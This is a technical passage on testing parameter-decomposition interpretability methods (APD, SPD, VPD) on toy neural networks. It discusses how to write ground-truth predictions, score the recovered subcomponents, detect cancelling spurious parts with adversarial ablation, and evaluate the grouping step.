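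This account predicts where in the sequence the network needs each matrix, and SPD's causal importances largely matched that prediction. The account does not predict how many subcomponents each matrix should have. SPD found one subcomponent in each of five matrices and 11 in the last, which carries the copied token's identity. Christensen and Smith think one dimension is too few to tell 128 possible tokens apart. Their explanation is plausible, but they offered it after the result, and it would have fitted 8 or 15 subcomponents just as well.

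The groups need the same care, because whether two subcomponents belong together can depend on a setting. Braun and colleagues base the decision on how many bits it takes to record what the network used on each input. Naming one of C components takes log₂C bits, and each rank-one part in it takes another α bits, where α is chosen by the user. Merging two parts saves log₂C bits on every input that uses both, because one name now covers them. It wastes α bits on every input that uses only one. Merging therefore pays when

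P(both) · log₂C > P(only one) · α

Parts that the network always uses together should merge at any setting, and parts that it never uses together should stay apart as long as α is above zero. For parts that it sometimes uses together, the expected answer has to include the value of α. VPD's grouping algorithm has its own cost function, so anyone testing that algorithm should redo the calculation with that function.

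A good test set contains at least one case where the pipeline should keep components separate, one where it should merge them, and one where their use overlaps. A single network can supply all three. For example, the tester can train the large identity model on data where each feature is present on 5% of inputs, features 1 and 2 always occur together, and features 3 and 4 occur together on 2.5% of inputs. After training, the tester writes down the following.

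| Subcomponents | Needed when | Expected grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 5 to 40 of W | Their own feature is present | 36 separate components |
| The part of W for features 1 and 2 | Features 1 and 2 are present | One component of rank two |
| Columns 3 and 4 of W | Their own feature is present | Merged if α is below about 2.8 bits, otherwise separate |
| The ten parts of the identity matrix | Any feature is present | One component of rank ten |

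The threshold of 2.8 bits comes from the inequality with C = 50, since 2.5% of inputs use both columns and 5% use only one. Running the grouping step at several values of α shows whether the merge happens near the predicted point. For the pair that should stay apart, the tester should focus on the two columns among 5 to 40 that point in the most similar directions, because an affinity based on the weights might wrongly join them even though the network seldom uses them together.

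The written prediction should also fix the details that could otherwise bend to fit the result:

1. Choose the threshold above which a causal importance counts as active. In SPD's three-layer residual network, many values sit slightly above zero and have little influence, and the run log suggests a cutoff such as 0.1.
2. Give the decomposition more subcomponents than it should need, and decide how small one must be to count as unused. Braun and colleagues used 130 components to find 100 functions because some stopped responding to any input during training.
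3. Fix the number of random starting points and report every run.
4. For each likely deviation, note which stage it would count against. Three subcomponents for feature 7 would be an error of the decomposition, even if the grouping step later joined them. Ten correct parts of the identity matrix with correct importances, left in two groups, would be an error of the grouping step.

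## Checking that the supposed ground truth is correct

The answer a tester writes down in advance can be wrong, because a trained network may have learned something the task description leaves out. This seems to have happened with what Braun and colleagues named the toy model of compressed computation, which approximates 100 functions with 50 neurons.

### A network that seemed to compute 100 functions

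The network has 100 inputs, most of them zero and the rest between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix embeds them in a 1,000-dimensional running vector called the residual stream. The 50 neurons take their input from the stream through an input matrix and add their result back through an output matrix. The transpose of the fixed matrix then maps the stream to the 100 outputs. Since the target is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) and the stream already contains xᵢ, the neurons seem to need to add only ReLU(xᵢ).

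The obvious strategy with 50 neurons and 100 inputs is to give 50 of the inputs one neuron each and ignore the rest. An ignored input causes a squared error of ReLU(x)², which averages 1/6 when x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Half the inputs cause this error, so the average per input present is 1/12 (about 0.083). The trained network reaches about 0.06, and its weights treat all 100 inputs alike. It therefore appeared to compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition.

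APD split the output matrix into about 100 parts, while SPD left it as one block of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues attributed the difference to APD's top-k setting. APD estimates how much each component matters on an input, keeps the k highest-ranked components, and trains those k to reproduce the output without the others. This could break up a block that every input needs. If one input is present and k is 1, the block would take the only place, leaving none for the component that reads the input. APD can avoid this by giving every component its own share of the output matrix.

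That explanation doesn't show which method was right. SPD also gives about 100 parts when the penalty on causal importance is higher, so anyone who expected 100 could say that the penalty had been too low. Calling one setting bad and the other good assumes that the block is the correct answer. To judge either result, a tester needs evidence of how the network computes its outputs that doesn't come from either method.

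### What the neurons were fitting

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025), Bhagat and colleagues traced the network's low error to the fixed random matrix. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but two of them typically overlap by about 0.03. Reading an input back from the residual stream therefore also picks up a little of every other input. If the rows of E are the 100 directions, the stream returns EEᵀx instead of x. To reach the target, the neurons have to supply

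ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EEᵀ

Bhagat and colleagues call M the mixing matrix. They built a simpler, essentially equivalent network with one layer of neurons and trained it directly on these targets, which let them vary M without otherwise changing the task.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Set M to zero | The error is no lower than with the strategy of ignoring half the inputs |
| Increase the size of a random M from zero | The error falls almost linearly at first, then rises again |
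| Replace M with a random symmetric matrix | The error is almost the same as with the original M |
| Train with M, then continue training without it | The error jumps at once to the level of the simple strategy or above |

The last experiment tests Braun and colleagues' suggestion that the residual stream might only make training easier. If that were its only effect, a network that had already found the good solution should have kept it after M was gone.

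A rough calculation suggests why an extra nuisance in the targets makes the task easier. For inputs that are positive as often as negative, the best straight-line approximation to ReLU(x) is x/2 (ignoring a constant), so the neurons roughly have to apply the matrix ½I + M. With 50 neurons, they can cover only about 50 of the 100 directions. Without M, every direction they skip adds the same error. With M, they can skip the directions in which M is negative, which adds less error because the required multiplier is closer to zero. If M is very large, those multipliers fall far below zero and skipping those directions adds more error again, which would fit the rise in error at the end of the second experiment.

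The trained weights are consistent with this. Bhagat and colleagues found that the directions the neurons read and write lie mostly in the 50-dimensional space where M is positive. But they have not fully explained the network. The weights they set by factorising the mixing matrix also beat the simple strategy, but over a smaller range of sizes of M, and they did not match the trained weights in detail. The "probably" in their title seems about right for the mechanism, though the evidence that the network's advantage depends on M is much stronger.

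They also found that the solution the network learns depends on how often inputs are present during training. When each input is present at most about 5% of the time, the weights spread over all 100 inputs. At 20% or more, the network gives about half the inputs a neuron each and approximates the rest with a constant offset. Braun and colleagues missed this because they tested each network only at the input frequency used to train it.

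These findings undermine the original ground truth, because the network gets its advantage from the correction for M, which the list of 100 ReLU functions leaves out. They don't show that SPD's block is correct, since Bhagat and colleagues did not test how the output matrix divides into mechanisms.

### The dispute over what SPD had recovered

Bhagat and colleagues published their findings on 23 June 2025. Four days later, Lucius Bushnaq announced the SPD paper, which lists compressed computation among the models whose true mechanisms SPD recovers. In the discussion, one reader objected that SPD had not split up the output matrix, which was the only interesting part, and that the network did not compute in superposition. The reader also pointed out that the random matrix stays fixed, so training can't change how the inputs interfere, whereas in a real network it can.

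One of SPD's developers, apparently Bushnaq (he refers to the "circuits in superposition" framework as his own), accepted the second point and agreed that the model was "not as great a testbed as we originally hoped". But he defended the block, arguing that a network that computes in superposition usually does best to use its output matrix as one linear transformation of everything at once, because reading out each result separately adds a lot of noise. He had once thought the opposite, until another researcher, Linda Linsefors, corrected him.

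This is a better kind of argument than pointing to SPD's output, because one could have made it before running SPD. But it is about networks that compute in superposition, and Bushnaq had just agreed that this network doesn't. One would have to make the argument again for a network whose neurons mostly fit a mixing matrix.

SPD's result on the input matrix is less informative than it looks as well. SPD found one subcomponent for each of the 100 inputs, as expected. But the 100 directions are linearly independent, so for each input there is a vector dᵢ that reads exactly xᵢ from the residual stream. Any input matrix W can then be replaced by

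Σ (W eᵢ)dᵢᵀ

where eᵢ is the direction of input i, without changing the network's output on any input. The sum has 100 rank-one parts, and an input needs only its own part. This holds for random weights too. SPD might therefore find the same 100 subcomponents in an untrained network, and a tester could check by decomposing the network before training it.

### Whether mechanisms add up to the weights

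Stefan Heimersheim, who supervised the work by Bhagat and colleagues, has questioned an assumption behind all these expected answers. The assumption, which he calls weight linearity, is that if parts sum to the original weights, the parts in use on each input can also work without the others.

His counterexample is a network that represents three features in two dimensions, using unit vectors 120° apart:

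v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

A matrix in the middle of this network multiplies everything by 5. The natural way to give each feature its own part is 5vᵢvᵢᵀ, which multiplies vᵢ by 5. Written out, with semicolons between rows, the three parts are:

| Part | Matrix |
|---|---|
| 5v₁v₁ᵀ | (5, 0; 0, 0) |
| 5v₂v₂ᵀ | (1.25, −2.17; −2.17, 3.75) |
| 5v₃v₃ᵀ | (1.25, 2.17; 2.17, 3.75) |
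| Sum | (7.5, 0; 0, 7.5) |
| Original matrix | (5, 0; 0, 5) |

The sum is 1.5 times the original. Scaling each part down by a third corrects the sum, but then the first part multiplies v₁ by only 3.33. The other two parts supply the remaining 1.67, so the network needs all three parts even when only one feature is present.

Parts of higher rank can meet both requirements. For example, the matrix 5(vᵢvᵢᵀ − ⅓(I − vᵢvᵢᵀ)) multiplies vᵢ by exactly 5, and the three such matrices sum to the original. But each part has rank two, so it is as complicated as the whole matrix. These parts also fail the stricter test that any combination of unneeded parts can be removed without changing the output. If the input is v₁ and the tester removes only the third part, the remaining second part changes the output by about 58% of its correct length.

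According to APD, this matrix contains a single component, and Heimersheim agrees. One reason, which he credits to Bushnaq, is that the same plane could hold 100 million feature directions, and a description with 100 million parts would be far longer than the four numbers in the matrix. Bushnaq also asks that every ablation in a decomposition correspond to a possible change to the original weights, but no change to this matrix removes its effect on one of the 100 million directions without affecting the others.

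The same arithmetic applies to the compressed computation model. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. A rank-one matrix that leaves one direction unchanged has trace 1, so 100 of them have a total trace of 100, whereas the 50-dimensional identity matrix has trace 50. Suppose we split the output matrix into 100 rank-one parts, each of which turns one input's pattern of neuron activations into the correct result. If the 50 neurons write in independent directions, this mismatch in trace means the parts can't sum to the original weights. Such a split can only be approximate, with the parts supplying on average half the strength they should. This is evidence against the original expectation that doesn't depend on SPD, but it doesn't show that one block is the right alternative.

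Heimersheim is more broadly concerned that the existing toy models don't test weight linearity. He accepts that it holds in the plain superposition model and in the hand-coded network of gated functions, but finds both examples unsatisfying because mechanisms that share no weights obviously add up. In a realistic network, several mechanisms would share a neuron, and their effects may not be separable. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 1 when a and b are both 1, but 0 if either is removed, so its output can't be split into separate contributions from a and b.

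Bushnaq replies that superposition allows more features than dimensions in the activations but doesn't allow more circuits than there are weights. In his theoretical constructions of networks that compute in superposition, the weights of the separate circuits sum to the weights of the whole, and he hasn't been able to find a general scheme in which they don't. These constructions make weight linearity more plausible, but they only show what a network could do, not what trained networks do. When Heimersheim raised the objection, he knew of no trained network that demonstrably worked this way, and he said he was unsure of the answer.

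A correct decomposition of the two simple models shows that the method works when weight linearity holds, but not what the method would return when that assumption fails. Testing that case requires a toy model in which several mechanisms share neurons and the ground truth doesn't assume weight linearity.

### When the method's criterion defines the truth

Bushnaq and colleagues define a network's mechanisms by the same three properties that SPD optimises for: the mechanisms sum to the network's weights, the network needs few of them on any input, and each is simple.

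A researcher may define "mechanism" this way, and the definition is useful because it applies to any network. But a test that derives its expected answer from this definition is circular, as it was for APD on the small superposition model. Any flaw in the objective also affects the expected answer, so a method can get a perfect score despite the flaw.

The definition also depends on judgement. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the properties can conflict, so they choose a weight for each and minimise the combined loss. Two researchers who chose different weights could have different ground truths for the same network, and both could report that their method had recovered the ground truth.

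A circular test can still find bugs, because if the answer minimises the objective and the method misses it, something has gone wrong in training. To learn more, the tester needs a prediction that the objective doesn't already imply. For instance, if a component implements the seventh gated function in a network, permanently deleting it should disable that function and nothing else, even on inputs with many more control bits on than any training input had. This prediction could fail, because the objective only constrains behaviour on the training inputs.

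### When several accounts fit the same network

Sometimes there is no single account to recover. Consider a network that takes two bits and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is on. It has four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The network's output is ½h₁ + ½h₂ + ½h₃ − h₄, and any output above 0.25 counts as 1. With only h₁ and h₂, the network compares the bits. With only h₃ and h₄, it counts the bits that are on and subtracts when both are. Each pair gives the right answer on all four inputs, and no other pair does. If the ground truth is "the smallest set of neurons that preserves the answer", there are two correct answers, and a tester who wrote down only one would mark the other wrong.

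A stricter rule can narrow the choice by requiring the output to stay correct under any partial removal of the other two neurons. The pair h₁ and h₂ then fails, because if h₃ stays on and h₄ is removed, the network wrongly outputs 1 when both bits are on. The pair h₃ and h₄ passes. But parameter decomposition concerns what the network needs on one input at a time, and there is again a tie in that case. When only the first bit is on, h₁ and h₃ each contribute ½, and keeping either is enough whatever happens to the rest.

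Each added rule leaves fewer accounts but makes the truth depend more on the rules, which again risks circularity. If the method also optimises the added rule, it will appear to have discovered an answer that the tester chose. It is usually better to accept several answers. The tester can list every account that fits, give full credit for any of them, and record separately which one the method returns. If the test requires a single answer, the tester can instead change the network, for example by removing two of the four neurons.

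### Checks to run before scoring

Researchers have since produced a version of the compressed computation model that does seem to compute in superposition. They removed the residual connection, which sets M to zero and leaves ReLU(x) as the whole target. A network trained on squared error still gave each of 50 inputs a neuron and ignored the rest, so they instead penalised the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors more than many small ones. The network then learned all 100 functions about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across functions was 3% of the mean, compared with about 100% under squared error. Their analysis of this network illustrates three checks that a tester should run on any trained toy model.

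One check is to derive the account of the mechanism without the method being tested. The analysts did this by reading the mechanism from the weights. Each input strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, the sets overlap, and the output matrix roughly inverts the input matrix. They then built new networks from hand-designed sets and only three adjustable numbers. The best had a loss 1.12 times that of the trained network, so the account captures most of what the network does, though the analysts can't yet explain the remaining variation in the weights. The check also includes running the decomposition on untrained weights and calculating the error of the simplest alternative, since that figure, 0.083, made the original result look surprising.

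**One check is to predict what a targeted ablation or swap will do.** If the set of active neurons identifies an input, moving one input's activations onto another input's neurons should make the network output the second input's function. The analysts tried this for every pair of inputs with sets of equal size, and it worked every time. Testers should also vary how many inputs are present at once, because Bhagat and colleagues found the second type of solution that way.

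If one feature of the setup is supposed to explain the network's performance, removing that feature and retraining should lower performance. But the new run may fail for unrelated reasons. To address this, Bhagat and colleagues also started from a network that already had the solution, and they changed the size of M gradually instead of only switching it off.

After a network passes these checks, the tester still has to translate the account into subcomponents. The old answer, a single output block that every input needs, probably doesn't hold for the repaired model. If a neuron is silent on a given input, removing its column of the output matrix doesn't change the result. A single positive input that activates six neurons would therefore need about six columns instead of all 50, and different inputs would need different, overlapping sets. Whether those columns should count as one component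 or many depends on the grouping rule.

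## Testing the decomposition step

The tester's written answer covers both outputs of the decomposition step, the subcomponents and their causal importances, and so should the test:

1. Match the learned subcomponents to the true ones.
2. Compare the direction and size of each matched pair.
3. Count the learned subcomponents of non-negligible size, including any without a match.
4. Compare the causal importances with the inputs on which the network should need each subcomponent.
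5. Ablate the supposedly unneeded subcomponents in many combinations and measure how much the output changes.

The published numbers for the superposition models come almost entirely from the second step.

### Direction and size

Let W[j] be column j of the weight matrix in a superposition model, which is the expected mechanism for feature j, and let P_c[j] be column j of the learned part P_c. For each true column, mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) finds the learned part whose own column j points most nearly the same way, then averages these best cosines over the n features:

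MMCS = (1/n) Σ_j max_c cos(P_c[j], W[j])

The mean L2 ratio (ML2R) compares lengths. If c*(j) is the part that gave the best cosine for column j, then

ML2R = (1/n) Σ_j ‖P_c*(j)[j]‖ / ‖W[j]‖

When a learned column matches the true one perfectly, their cosine similarity is 1 and the ratio of the learned column's length to the true column's length is also 1. If the true column is (0.6, 0.8) and the learned one is (0.54, 0.72), the cosine similarity is still 1, but the length ratio is 0.9.

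| Model | APD: MMCS | APD: ML2R | SPD: MMCS | SPD: ML2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, small | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Superposition, large | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| Small, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Large, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD's components point in the right directions but are about 11% too short in the small model and 7% too short in the large one. APD's training objective probably causes this shrinkage. To keep components simple, it penalises the singular values of their matrices. A rank-one matrix has only one nonzero singular value, which is its size, so a smaller component incurs a smaller penalty. Since the components must still add up to W, other components have to supply the missing length. Braun and colleagues suspect that interference between features contributes, because components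 that each contain a little of several mechanisms can reproduce the noise in the network's output.

SPD penalizes the causal importances, not the weights, so the penalty doesn't push the subcomponents to shrink. The importances may shrink instead, but this does little harm because an importance only limits how far SPD may turn a subcomponent down.

The last ratio in the table is a little odd because the matched parts are 3% too long on average. The standard deviation is only 0.001, so this is unlikely to be chance. If all the parts add up to W, some other part must be subtracting the extra 3%. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the recovery as perfect, and a 3% error hardly matters for most purposes. But ML2R is an average, so parts that are 50% too long can offset parts that are 50% too short. A tester should also report the smallest and largest ratios.

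SPD's scores cover only W, even for the two models with an identity matrix. MMCS would be the wrong score for the identity matrix, because a correct split can use any pair of perpendicular directions. If those directions lie at 45° to the axes, both scores are 0.71. For such a block, the tester should instead check the sum of the parts, as described earlier, and check that the number of parts equals the rank.

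### Two large parts that cancel

Perfect scores on W don't guarantee a correct decomposition either. In the simplest counterexample, a method whose parts can have any rank, such as APD, returns W itself as the only part. Each column matches exactly, so MMCS and ML2R are both 1, even though the method hasn't decomposed anything.

SPD's parts have rank one, which rules out that answer for these models but still allows others. Suppose a method has found all five columns of the small network exactly. Each column has length 1, and together they point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with the first along the horizontal axis. Now add two spurious parts, J and −J, where J is the 2×5 matrix with zeros in its first row and 10s in its second. Both have rank one, and each is about 22 times as large as a true part.

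Adding J and −J to the true parts doesn't change MMCS. Their columns are vertical and the nearest true column is 18° away, so the true parts still give the best cosines. ML2R doesn't change either, because it uses only those best matches. The parts still add up to W because J and −J cancel.

| Check | Correct decomposition | With J and −J added |
|---|---|---|
| MMCS | 1 | 1 |
| ML2R | 1 | 1 |
| Error in the sum of the parts | 0 | 0 |
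| Parts of non-negligible size | 5 | 7 |
| Average best match of a learned part to a true one | 1 | 0.84 |
| Error when all unneeded parts are fully removed | 0 | 0 |
| Average error when each unneeded part is ablated by a random amount | 0 | 3.3 |
| Largest error under any ablation of unneeded parts | 0 | 10 |

The last three rows show the error in the hidden layer when one feature is present with value 1 and the method gives J and −J a causal importance of 0. In this case, the correct hidden-layer vector has length 1.

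Counting is the easiest way to catch the extra parts. Bushnaq and colleagues did something close to this on the small networks. They gave SPD 20 subcomponents for W, and only five ended up with a noticeable size. A count alone can fail to reveal a spurious part if a true one is missing.

Matching in reverse, from each learned part to its nearest true part, shows which learned parts don't correspond to any true one. This comparison should use whole matrices, because single columns of J come within 18° of true columns. It is easy to compute for rank-one matrices, since the cosine similarity of uvᵀ and pqᵀ is cos(u, p) · cos(v, q). The best match for J has a cosine of only 0.43, as does the best match for −J.

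Reverse matching also detects when SPD wrongly merges two mechanisms into one part. If two columns of W point in exactly opposite directions, a single rank-one part can contain both. MMCS and ML2R stay at 1, but the combined part has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with either true mechanism. SPD's penalty doesn't favour splitting the part, because the network needs it only when it would need at least one of the two halves.

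This may explain the language-model subcomponents that seemed to do two unrelated jobs. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, which job a subcomponent did depended on whether the input had a strong positive or strong negative component along v. VPD therefore adds a penalty that is larger for one subcomponent needed on half of all inputs than for two combined that are each needed on a quarter.

The residual networks need a different measure because their embedding is random, so the columns of the weight matrix don't correspond to features. The APD and SPD papers compare each neuron's contribution to each feature, which is how strongly the neuron reads the feature multiplied by how strongly it writes to that feature's output. A neuron that reads feature 7 with strength 0.5 and writes to output 7 with strength 0.8 contributes 0.4. SPD's subcomponents matched the target network closely on this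 measure, except that in the two-layer network their contributions were consistently a little too large, for reasons Bushnaq and colleagues don't understand. Like MMCS, this measure keeps only the best match for each feature, so it can miss surplus parts.

### Why removing parts completely is not enough

Completely removing every unneeded part doesn't expose J and −J, because both are removed together and their sum is zero. A training objective that tests only complete removal also fails to detect them, and it sometimes gives a wrong answer a better score than the right one.

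The small network with the identity matrix I needs both subcomponents of I whenever a feature is present. A cheating method could instead create five parts W[j]W[j]ᵀ, one for each feature. When only feature 1 is present, the hidden vector is a multiple of W[1], and W[1]W[1]ᵀ passes it on unchanged. The method can therefore mark only that part as needed.

The five parts add up to 2.5 I, so the method also adds −1.5 I to make the total match the network's weights. It splits this correction into two rank-one parts that it marks as never needed, and the network appears to need one part instead of two. If the objective tests only complete removal, this wrong decomposition scores better than the correct one on inputs with a single feature.

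Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme version, a lookup table. For every training input, a method creates a part that produces the right output on that input alone. It then adds a filler part that makes the total equal the original weights, and marks the filler as never needed. Every input uses one part and gives the right output, but the parts don't explain how the network works, and one could even construct them without looking inside it.

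SPD's random ablations prevent this. For a part with causal importance g, the multiplier is

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each part. Filler can no longer hide, because it is partly switched on nearly all the time. In the identity example, the random multipliers produce a typical error of 56% of the correct vector's length. The errors average out to zero over many draws, but the training loss measures the error on each draw separately, so they don't cancel there.

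The same random multipliers reveal J and −J. If their multipliers are 0.8 and 0.3, half of J is left over and adds 5 to a hidden vector that should have length 1. The method could avoid this by giving both parts an importance of 1, so that they always cancel. But the fourth step would detect that, because the network would appear to need three parts for an input with one feature.

SPD draws one set of multipliers per training step. It also runs a second version of the test that ablates the parts of only one matrix at a time, because ablating all the matrices at once gives a noisy training signal.

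Braun and colleagues had already stated the stricter condition for APD, including partial ablation in any combination, but considered it too computationally demanding to check directly. APD instead estimates importance from gradients, which only approximate the effect of removing a part. The SPD team used random ablation only to check finished decompositions until Stefan Heimersheim suggested training on it. Training on it improved the method but made the check less independent, since a decomposition trained to keep working under random ablation will tend to pass a random ablation test.

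An ablation test also needs a control to show that it can detect damage. On the 100-function network, Braun and colleagues removed half of APD's components at random. The output changed only slightly when they spared the components for the features present in the input, but the error increased a great deal when they deliberately removed those components too.

The errors in each kind of run also fell into two clusters, because some components partly handled a second feature. Removing such a component increased the error when the second feature was present, even though the test had counted the component as irrelevant. An average over all runs would have hidden this, so plotting the whole distribution of errors is worthwhile.

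### Searching for the worst combination

Random ablation easily finds one large cancelling pair but can miss many small ones. For example, if 100 pairs replace J and −J, each adding 0.01 to the hidden vector and subtracting it again along the same direction, random multipliers typically give an error of about 0.04 because the leftovers mostly offset one another. Removing only the 100 negative parts gives an error of 1, as large as the correct vector. The typical random error grows with the square root of the number of pairs, while the worst-case error grows linearly.

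VPD searches for such combinations by adjusting the values of r with gradient ascent, then trains the subcomponents to withstand the ones it finds. It also applies the same ablations to the part of each weight matrix that the subcomponents don't account for, so that part can't make up for anything they miss.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that random ablation was enough for many toy models and that they recognised the importance of the worst case only when they moved to language models. This makes sense, since a network with 20 subcomponents has far fewer small errors that can combine than one with thousands. Success on a small toy model, measured with random ablation, is therefore weak evidence that a method avoids this kind of failure.

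The result depends heavily on how long the search runs. The table gives the KL divergence between the decomposed language model's next-token predictions and the original's. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is 0 when they are identical.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
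| 320 | 40.2 |

A claim that a decomposition withstands adversarial ablation means little without the number of steps used in the adversarial search. In a small toy model, the tester can often try every on-off combination instead. With one feature present in the small superposition network, a correct decomposition has four unneeded columns, so there are only 16 combinations to try.

However, a decomposition should not have to withstand every possible combination of removals on every input. In a network with superposition, mechanisms that an input doesn't use still add a little noise. If 100 such mechanisms each contribute 0.01 with a random sign, the total is typically about 0.1, but an adversary can raise it to about 0.5 by removing only the negative ones. That error looks much like the damage from 100 cancelling pairs, even though the decomposition may be entirely correct.

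VPD deals with this by applying the same ablation values to a whole batch of inputs. The signs of the noise change from one input to the next, so a combination chosen to exploit them on one input shouldn't do much harm on the others. But the cancelling pairs push the hidden vector the same way on every input that contains a feature, so a single combination damages all of those inputs. A tester can run the search twice, once with a shared combination and once with the adversary choosing a new one for each input. If the damage is large only in the second search, interference is the more likely cause.

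During training, VPD keeps one set of adversarial values and improves it by three steps on each batch. This takes little compute but might leave the search stuck at a poor local optimum. The evaluation starts a new search on every batch and runs it for longer. Toy-model tests should do the same, because the adversary used in training may have stopped finding the remaining weaknesses.

### Which inputs activate which parts

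To test the causal importances, Bushnaq and colleagues set one input feature at a time to 0.75 and all the others to zero, then record the importance of every subcomponent. This gives a grid with one row per feature and one column per subcomponent.

For the 100-function network, the grid for the input matrix should have one bright cell in each row and each column. If the single-block account above is right, the grid for the output matrix should have about 50 columns that are bright in many rows. The pattern within those columns can look noisy because a block has no preferred set of rank-one parts.

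| Penalty on causal importance | What the grids show |
|---|---|
| Too low | Several subcomponents of the input matrix respond to the same feature |
| Right | One subcomponent of the input matrix per feature; 50 for the output matrix |
| Too high | About 100 subcomponents for the output matrix; importances on the diagonal far below 1, with high reconstruction error |

Under a high penalty, the output matrix split largely because of how SPD handled importances near zero. SPD let them fall slightly below zero to keep training from stalling. This could make a multiplier negative, so that a part was subtracted instead of removed. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report that the splitting mostly disappears once the multipliers can't go negative. The split is therefore weak evidence that the output matrix really has 100 parts.

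The cap on subcomponents needs similar care. The published settings for the one-layer network allowed SPD only 100 subcomponents per matrix, so it could not have found more in the input matrix. The two- and three-layer runs allowed 400 and 500 per matrix, so their counts of 100 and 102 are stronger evidence.

The grids can also make the decomposition look cleaner than it is. To draw them, the team goes through the features in order and, for each one, picks the unused subcomponent with the highest importance as the next column. This sorting makes the diagonal brighter even when the importances are partly random. It is safer to apply the threshold from the written answer and count the wrongly active cells and the wrongly inactive cells.

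Inputs with a single feature are the easiest case. In SPD, the predictor for each subcomponent is a tiny network that receives a single number, the amount of the subcomponent's direction v in the layer's input. That number is fairly easy to interpret when only one feature is present, but with three, a subcomponent in a later layer may receive the same number from its own feature or from the overlap of two others. The tester should therefore repeat the check with several features at once, with small values, and with negative values where the task allows them.

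The subcomponents may be right even if the predicted importances are wrong. To check, the tester can replace the predicted importances with those in the written answer and repeat the ablations. If the ablations no longer change the network's output, the error was in the predictor. If they still do, either the subcomponents or the written answer is also wrong.

### Settings and random starting points

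A method can pass all these tests at one carefully chosen setting and fail at most others. APD had this problem, as small changes in k, the number of active components, spoiled the result. Components outside the top k received no training signal on a given batch, so training on that batch couldn't correct the error when a component was wrongly left out. SPD's random multipliers are almost never exactly zero, so every subcomponent can keep receiving a training signal.

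SPD still needs a coefficient for the penalty on causal importance. The penalty is the sum of the importances, each raised to the power p. In theory, any coefficient above zero would work if training had no random noise, computers had unlimited precision, and unused mechanisms had no effect on the output. In practice, the SPD paper uses different settings for different networks.

| Model | Penalty coefficient | p | Training steps | Neurons in each importance predictor |
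|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, small, with or without identity | 0.003 | 1 | 40,000 | 16 |
| Superposition, large, with or without identity | 0.0001 | 2 | 40,000 | 16 |
| Residual, one layer | 0.00001 | 2 | 30,000 | 16 |
| Residual, two layers | 0.00001 | 2 | 50,000 | 16 |
| Residual, three layers | 0.000005 | 2 | 200,000 | 128 |

The coefficients differ by a factor of up to 600. They aren't directly comparable, because the networks differ in size and in how large their output errors are, but someone with a new network couldn't just copy one. Bushnaq and colleagues call the coefficient much more forgiving than APD's k, and their success on more models supports this. In their sweep on the one-layer network, however, only the middle of the five coefficients shown gives the expected pattern, so we can't tell from it how wide the working range is.

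Someone testing a method on a toy model can adjust its settings until it recovers the known answer, which isn't possible with a language model because the right answer is unknown. A toy-model report should therefore give the whole range of settings that recovers the answer, for example "correct from 0.00001 to 0.0001, tested at ten values", and describe what goes wrong above and below that range.

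Better still, the tester can choose the setting by a rule that doesn't use the known answer, and only then score the result. The SPD paper suggests several signs to look for:

- The decomposed network performs nearly as well as the original.
- Any remaining error is no larger than interference between features could plausibly cause.
- At least some importances reach 1 on most inputs. If they don't, the penalty is probably too high.

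These signs are better at detecting a penalty that is too high than one that is too low. When the penalty is too low, the output is accurate and many importances reach 1, but the method uses several subcomponents where one would do. A sensible rule might be to raise the penalty until the output error starts to grow noticeably, then lower it slightly. This rule doesn't require the ground truth, and a toy model can be used to test whether it picks a setting that works.

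The team also suggests inserting a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, into a language model and tuning the decomposition until it recovers the mechanism. This would provide a small piece of ground truth in a real network, though settings that work for an inserted identity matrix may not work for the rest of the network.

The random starting point can matter as much as the settings. SPD's results were stable across starting points on the plain superposition models but varied on the two- and three-layer networks. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that some runs may start badly, but they don't say how often a run fails. The failure rate matters because the claim that SPD finds mechanisms spanning several layers is based on these networks. A method that works in only one run out of ten would be nearly useless on a network where nobody can recognise the good run.

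Showing only the best run doesn't reveal how often a method succeeds. If a method succeeds half the time, the chance of at least one success in five runs is 97%. Even ten successes in ten runs don't prove that a method is reliable, since one that fails a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of that result. Besides reporting every run, the tester should say whether the failed runs have visibly higher losses than the successful ones. If they do, a user without ground truth could identify the failed runs and discard them.

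## Testing the grouping step on correct inputs

To test the grouping step alone, the tester skips the decomposition and takes the subcomponents and causal importances from the written answer. Any error in the groups must then come from the grouping step.

This test is easy to run on VPD's algorithm because the algorithm doesn't use the weights. It takes only a table with a row for each input, a column for each subcomponent, and a 1 wherever the network needs that subcomponent on that input. A few lines of code can produce such a table without training a network.

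### How VPD's algorithm groups subcomponents

As described earlier, the algorithm rounds the causal importances to 0 or 1, starts with each subcomponent in its own group and merges groups step by step. Let s_i be the number of inputs on which the network needs group i. Bushnaq and colleagues choose the merges as follows:

1. Calculate how much each possible merge of two groups would change the total cost.
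2. Pick one merge at random, strongly favouring those that lower the cost most. Repeat until only one group is left.
3. Find the point in this sequence where merging stopped lowering the cost, and return the groups from that point.

The cost of a division into k groups is

L = Σ s_i (log₂k + α r_i)

Here r_i is the rank of group i, which the algorithm takes to be the number of subcomponents in it, and α is a setting the user chooses.

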